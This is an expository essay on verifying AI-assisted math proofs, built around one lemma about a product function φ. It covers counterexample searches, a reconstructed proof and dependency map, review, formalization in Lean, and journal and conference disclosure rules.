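The author planned to turn any set into an initial one, step by step, without raising φ, but needed a rule for the steps. Claude suggested ten rules, then wrote Python scripts that found counterexamples to all ten. The author and Claude kept adding rules until they had 24, and the scripts had found counterexamples to 22 of them. This took less than two hours, and the author estimates that working alone would have taken hours or days.

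Claude then tried to prove one of the two surviving rules but made no progress. The author suggested treating φ as a function of the size of one extra element. With this hint, Claude produced a proof in about five minutes, and the author judged it correct.

### Trying to break the statement

Writing out the statement before reading the proof reveals several details. Every factor of φ(I) contains the same sum S(I), so adding one index to I changes every factor. A product with no factors is 1, so φ of the empty set is 1. The left-hand side of the lemma includes the empty set, but the right-hand side does not, because its initial sets begin with {1}.

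The comparison in step 2 depends on what the researcher wants to use. The lemma equates two minimum values, so some best set is initial, but not necessarily every one. If μ₁ and μ₂ are equal, {1} and {2} have the same value of φ, and for small δ both are best. A researcher whose argument requires a unique best set can't use this lemma and should stop here.

For step 3, three numbers are few enough to try every set by hand. With μ = (3, 2, 1) and δ = 1, the values are:

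| I | S(I) | φ(I) |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1 |
| {1} | 4 | 0.250 |
| {2} | 3 | 0.333 |
| {3} | 2 | 0.500 |
| {1, 2} | 6 | 0.333 |
| {1, 3} | 5 | 0.320 |
| {2, 3} | 4 | 0.375 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 7 | 0.350 |

The set {1} has the smallest value and is initial, so the lemma passes this check. The table also shows why two natural rules for lowering φ fail. The set {1, 3} skips 2. Replacing 3 with 2 raises φ from 0.320 to 0.333, and adding 2 while keeping 3 raises it to 0.350. Only removing 3 lowers it.

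Always removing the largest index doesn't work either. With the same numbers and δ = 10, φ({1, 3}) is 0.730. Removing 3 raises it to 0.769, while replacing 3 by 2 lowers it to 0.693. The right move depends on δ, so Claude had a useful idea in deriving two sets from I and hoping that at least one of them is better.

Extreme values of δ are also a quick test. If δ is very large, φ(I) is roughly 1 minus the sum of the chosen numbers divided by δ, so the full set is best. If δ is close to 0, φ({1}) is close to 0 and no other set does better. Both sets are initial, so a script should concentrate on values of δ in between. Its test cases should include equal numbers, zeros and one number much larger than the rest. For ten numbers, it can compare all 1,024 sets.

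Dropping a hypothesis shows whether a proof has to use it. The lemma is false without the ordering. With the unsorted numbers μ = (1, 3) and δ = 1, φ({2}) is 0.25, but the initial sets {1} and {1, 2} give 0.5 and 0.32. Any correct proof must therefore use the ordering. If δ is 0 and μ₁ is positive, however, φ({1}) is 0. Since φ is never negative, both minima are 0 and the lemma still holds wherever φ is defined. A particular proof may still need δ to be positive.

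A search for counterexamples can also miss one. While the search was still going on, the most promising rule in the post was to remove the largest index or fill the first gap. Take μ = (3, 2), δ = 0.5 and I = {2}, for which φ is 0.2. Removing 2 leaves the empty set, with φ = 1, and filling the gap gives {1, 2}, with φ = 0.289. Both are worse, so the rule is false as worded. The scripts may have left out sets with one element, or counted a gap only between two chosen indices. The lemma still holds here because φ({1}) is 0.143, but a proof based on that rule would have to treat {2} separately.

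### Reconstructing the proof

The post outlines Claude's proof in a few sentences. The version below is reconstructed from that outline and may differ from Claude's in its details. It uses a slightly different rule, which either removes the largest index or replaces it with the first missing one. For {1, 4}, the two candidates are {1} and {1, 2}.

Let I be a non-empty set that isn't initial. Let ℓ be its largest index, J = I \ {ℓ}, and g the smallest index missing from I. Because I isn't initial, g < ℓ, so μ_g ≥ μ_ℓ. The claim is that φ(I) ≥ min(φ(J), φ(J ∪ {g})).

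Now add to J an imaginary element of size m, where m can be any number from 0 to μ_g, and let x = S(J) + m. The factor for the new element is (x − m)/x, and its numerator is S(J), which doesn't change with m. If J has p elements, the logarithm of φ is

constant − (p + 1) log x + Σ log(x − μ_i),

where the sum runs over the elements of J. At m = 0 the function gives φ(J), at m = μ_ℓ it gives φ(I), and at m = μ_g it gives φ(J ∪ {g}). Because μ_ℓ lies between 0 and μ_g, the claim follows if the function takes its lowest value at one end of the interval.

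At a point where the slope is zero,

Σ 1/(x − μ_i) = (p + 1)/x.

The second derivative is

(p + 1)/x² − Σ 1/(x − μ_i)².

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the square of a sum of p numbers is at most p times the sum of their squares. Here, this makes Σ 1/(x − μ_i)² at least (p + 1)²/(p x²). The second derivative is therefore at most

(p + 1)/x² − (p + 1)²/(p x²) = −(p + 1)/(p x²),

which is negative. Every point with zero slope is therefore a peak. The function has no dip inside the interval, so its lowest value is at an end.

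Repeating the step turns I into an initial set without raising φ, which proves the lemma.

### Mapping the steps

A dependency map lists each step of a proof with everything that step uses. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* gives an AI checker a strict version of this task. The checker splits the proof into the smallest possible steps and writes out the exact form of every fact each step uses. It accepts a step only when each of those facts has a proof or a precise source, even if the fact looks standard. A short map is enough for this lemma.

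| Step | What it uses |
|---|---|
| A. The sizes 0, μ_ℓ and μ_g give φ(J), φ(I) and φ(J ∪ {g}) | The definition of φ |
| B. μ_ℓ lies between 0 and μ_g | The ordering, and μ_ℓ ≥ 0 |
| C. The logarithms exist | δ > 0 |
| D. Every point with zero slope is a peak | C, Cauchy–Schwarz, and p at least 1 |
| E. φ(I) is at least the smaller of φ(J) and φ(J ∪ {g}) | A, B, D |
| F. Repeating the step ends at an initial set | E, and a reason why it ends |
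| G. The two minima are equal | F, and something about the empty set |

Writing the right-hand column reveals three places where the reconstruction is incomplete. In D, the calculation divides by p, which is 0 if I has only one element and J is empty, so this case needs its own line. The function is then δ/(δ + m), which never increases as m grows, so its lowest value is at m = μ_g. Here g is 1, so {1} is at least as good as I.

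Step F needs a reason why the process ends. Removing ℓ, or replacing it with the smaller index g, always lowers the sum of the indices in the set. That sum is a whole number, so it can't fall forever and the process must end. It can end only at a set with no gap. The process never has to pass through the empty set, because a set with one element moves to {1}.

The empty set still has to be handled in G because it belongs to the left-hand side. Since φ(∅) = 1 and φ({1}) ≤ 1, it can safely be left out of the right-hand side.

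The map also shows where the proof uses each hypothesis. The logarithm of x − μ_i needs x to be larger than μ_i, and x is at least δ + μ_i, so δ > 0 is enough. If δ were 0 and J were {1}, the proof would take the logarithm of 0 at m = 0. The proof uses the ordering only in B. The lemma is false for the unsorted example μ = (1, 3), so the proof should fail there, and it fails at B because the set {2} has μ_ℓ = 3 and μ_g = 1, which puts μ_ℓ outside the interval.

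A number from the earlier table can test the formulas. For I = {1, 3} with μ = (3, 2, 1) and δ = 1, the function is

4(1 + m)/(4 + m)².

At m = 0, 1 and 2, the function gives 0.250, 0.320 and 0.333, which match the values for {1}, {1, 3} and {1, 2}. It peaks at m = 2, where x = 6. The second derivative of its logarithm there is 2/36 − 1/9 = −1/18, which equals the bound, −2/36. They have to agree because J has one element, and Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality for a single number. A wrong factor in the bound would probably have shown up here.

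### Citations and the hardest step

Cauchy–Schwarz is the only outside theorem in this proof, and it holds for all real numbers, so step 5 takes a minute. Most research proofs cite results with more conditions, so the researcher has to open each cited paper and check the theorem's hypotheses. An automatic check of the references is not enough. The tool that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built marks a reference as verified if an online search finds a paper with the same author surname or more than half the same title words. They made it lenient on purpose because they wanted it only to flag suspicious references for a person to review. A reference can therefore pass even if the paper doesn't contain the theorem.

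The hardest step is D, where Claude was stuck until the author's hint. To rederive it, the checker puts the text away and keeps only the goal, which is to show that the function has no dip. One way is to multiply the slope of the logarithm by x. Since x/(x − μ_i) equals 1 + μ_i/(x − μ_i), the p ones cancel most of the p + 1, leaving

Σ μ_i/(x − μ_i) − 1.

Each term of the sum gets smaller as x grows, or stays at zero if μ_i is zero. The expression can therefore change sign only once, from positive to negative. This means the function can't fall and then rise, so its lowest value is at an endpoint.

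This is shorter than the original argument and doesn't need Cauchy–Schwarz. It also covers the case where J is empty, because the sum is then zero and the slope is always negative. Rederiving a step won't always give a better proof, but it forces the checker to work out why the step holds instead of accepting the given reason. If the attempt fails, the checker can reread the written version with a clearer idea of what makes the step hard. A checker who still can't follow it should treat the proof as unchecked, however convincing the rest is.

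### Review and formal proof

The reviewer in step 7 should not have worked on the proof, and preferably both a person and a model should review it. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. The models' objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as settling the matter.

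The review prompt in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) warns that another proof of the same result is not evidence that the proof under review is valid. For example, the shorter argument for step D doesn't show that the Cauchy–Schwarz calculation is correct. The prompt also instructs the reviewer not to answer "inconclusive" merely because a proof is difficult.

The review is finished when every objection has a written answer and a reviewer with a fresh view finds nothing else of substance.

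Whether to formalize depends partly on how much work it takes. This lemma should be among the easier ones to formalize, because it needs only finite sums, logarithms and one derivative. Even short calculations can take some work, though. In *Formally proving a calculation with Claude and Lean* (2026), Claude's first file didn't compile. Claude fixed it in eight rounds using only the error messages, but four steps were still marked "sorry". Three of them were standard facts about integrals that Mathlib already contains.

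*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that comparing the formal statement with the intended one is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are far shorter. In this lemma, the case to check is n = 0. Mathematicians would assume that there is at least one number, but a formal version has to state that assumption. Without it, the left-hand side is 1, from the empty set, and the right-hand side is the minimum of an empty set. A version that uses Mathlib's greatest lower bound as the minimum would be false, because Mathlib sets that bound to 0 for an empty set of real numbers. An agent that can't prove this version might correctly add n ≥ 1, or it might change something the researcher needs.

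### How far to go

For a side remark that nothing else depends on, the first three steps are usually enough. The text should then describe the remark as supported by examples, or as having an AI-written proof that nobody has checked in full. Koren would accept a single unchecked pass only for a result small enough to verify by eye, and would require the full set of checks as soon as another claim depends on it. A remark can come to need those checks without anyone noticing, for example when the researcher cites it in a later proof, so the description has to stay with it.

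A published theorem needs steps 1 to 7 and the record. At least one author should be able to explain every step of the proof without the agent's help. A formal proof is worth the effort if the argument is too long to read with care, if few people could referee it, or if other papers will build on it. For a half-page proof like this one, a careful reader gives almost as much assurance as a formal proof.

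If software or policy depends on the result, the researcher should add the formal proof and then check how the result is used. Suppose a program uses this lemma to search 30 sets instead of a billion. If someone gives it the unsorted numbers 1 and 3, with δ = 1, it returns 0.32 instead of 0.25, without an error message. A formal proof of the lemma can't prevent this, because the lemma assumes sorted numbers and its proof doesn't cover the program. The program should sort its input, and a test should compare its answers with a full search on small cases. Similarly, a correct error bound for independent observations is little help to a regulator whose data come from several members of each household.

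At any level, the researcher can also give up on the agent's proof. If each repair creates a new gap, it may be quicker to write a new proof, as Conitzer did.

### What to record

A useful record separates what people checked, what AI checked and what nobody has checked, as Tianle Liu's paper on random rotations does. Liu reports checking the theorem's statement, the overall structure, the main reductions and the chain of dependencies, and warns that the line-by-line check is unfinished. AI agents repeated exact calculations, and a collaborator ran two further audits with Claude Opus 5. Liu treats agreement among AI agents as a reason for further checking and promises to report progress in later versions.

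Favorable findings need to be reported with the same care. Sienicki and Sienicki collected assessments of OpenAI's ten August results and found no confirmed substantive error, but they add that this doesn't mean human reviewers have reconstructed every informal proof.

Koren recommends keeping a list of open obligations from the start of a project and publishing it with the paper. When a claim is verified or turns out to be false, its entry gives the reason. Koren also keeps the verifier's transcripts, the scripts with their random seeds, and the objections the researcher dismissed. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the researcher dismissed a real error as a false alarm.

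For the lemma, a record might read:

The author posed the lemma and suggested varying the size of one element. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed rules for changing a set, wrote the scripts that refuted 22 of 24 rules, and wrote the proof. A colleague checked every line, added the case of a single index, and found a second argument for the main step. Nobody has formalized the proof.

This example is invented, since the post mentions no colleague. A reader can see from its four sentences which checks are still worth doing.

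### What others may ask for

Many papers still contain no such record. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, looked at 152 papers in classical analysis and representation theory posted in one week of September. Of these, 85 (56 percent) had no statement about AI, and 53 (35 percent) reported using it for the mathematics. De Bie thinks the share that used it this way is probably higher. He advises authors to name the models, the parts of the paper they affected, and their role, such as exploring, proving or reviewing. He also advises authors who used no AI to say so.

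The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, also asks for disclosure. It holds the human authors entirely responsible for correctness and citations, and asks for formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate".

Boldt wants stricter norms for results obtained with language models. Authors would have to write an explanation for human readers, supply a formal proof, and publish the exact prompts, the model version and the harness. Boldt fears that prompting could otherwise become a secret art, like solving the cubic equation in the sixteenth century. OpenAI published the full two-page prompt behind its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem in graph theory, but not the model version. With both the prompt and the model version, others could repeat the attempt several times and compare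 the results, much as chemists do.

Nobody asks this much of other mathematicians, but Boldt argues that authors who use AI do substantially less work and should carry a heavier burden of proof, partly to protect referees from a flood of poor papers. That is a good reason to make papers easy to check, but it doesn't always call for a formal proof, since a referee can check the product lemma, for example, from half a page of prose.

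Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, agrees that authors should disclose substantive AI use, but thinks the public statement should normally describe what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, without advertising a product. A reader who wants to check the proof has a practical reason to prefer Boldt's rule. A model tends to miss the kinds of error it makes, so the reader needs to know which model wrote the proof to choose a different one as a checker.

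In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts considers most disclosures far too short. A sentence naming the model that proved Lemma 1 gives credit without describing the method. Huiberts would like a full section reporting how many sessions each model needed, how often it found the key idea, what it cost, which hints it received and what it left out, along with the raw transcripts. *Maths with Claude* already includes some of this, such as the number of failed rules and the hint that led to the proof. If more papers reported failed attempts, readers could begin to estimate success rates from case reports.

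Conferences have started to make their own rules on AI use. AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning, requires authors to put an AI use statement just before the references, even if they used no AI. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone much further for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name, and the organizers post every submission publicly. Authors and reviewers may use AI, and the committee suggests including an "AI methodology" paragraph in every paper.

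STOC's call for papers also requires that all authors be human and take full responsibility, and that the proofs be complete enough for someone to verify the main claims. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a listed author must appear in it and give the talk in person, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's public list contains 1,665.

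A video tests whether the authors understand their argument, not whether it is correct. People can give a clear talk about a proof with a wrong sign on page 30. Reviewers may not read that far, because the committee promises to read only the abstract, the table of contents and the first twelve pages. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes serving on the committee of SODA 2027, an algorithms conference with a similar rule. Of the 42 papers assigned to him, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. One of these received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. SODA had required disclosure of AI use, but Kretschmer found the disclosure requirement too vague to be of much use. A researcher who wants to use a lemma from page 30 of an accepted paper should therefore check it as if nobody had refereed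 it.

Some authors won't be able to finish checking their proof. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a website where people can post AI-written proofs for others to examine, correct and explain, and where checking would count as a contribution in its own right. Trombetti acknowledges posting AI-written solutions to open problems in group theory without checking every detail.
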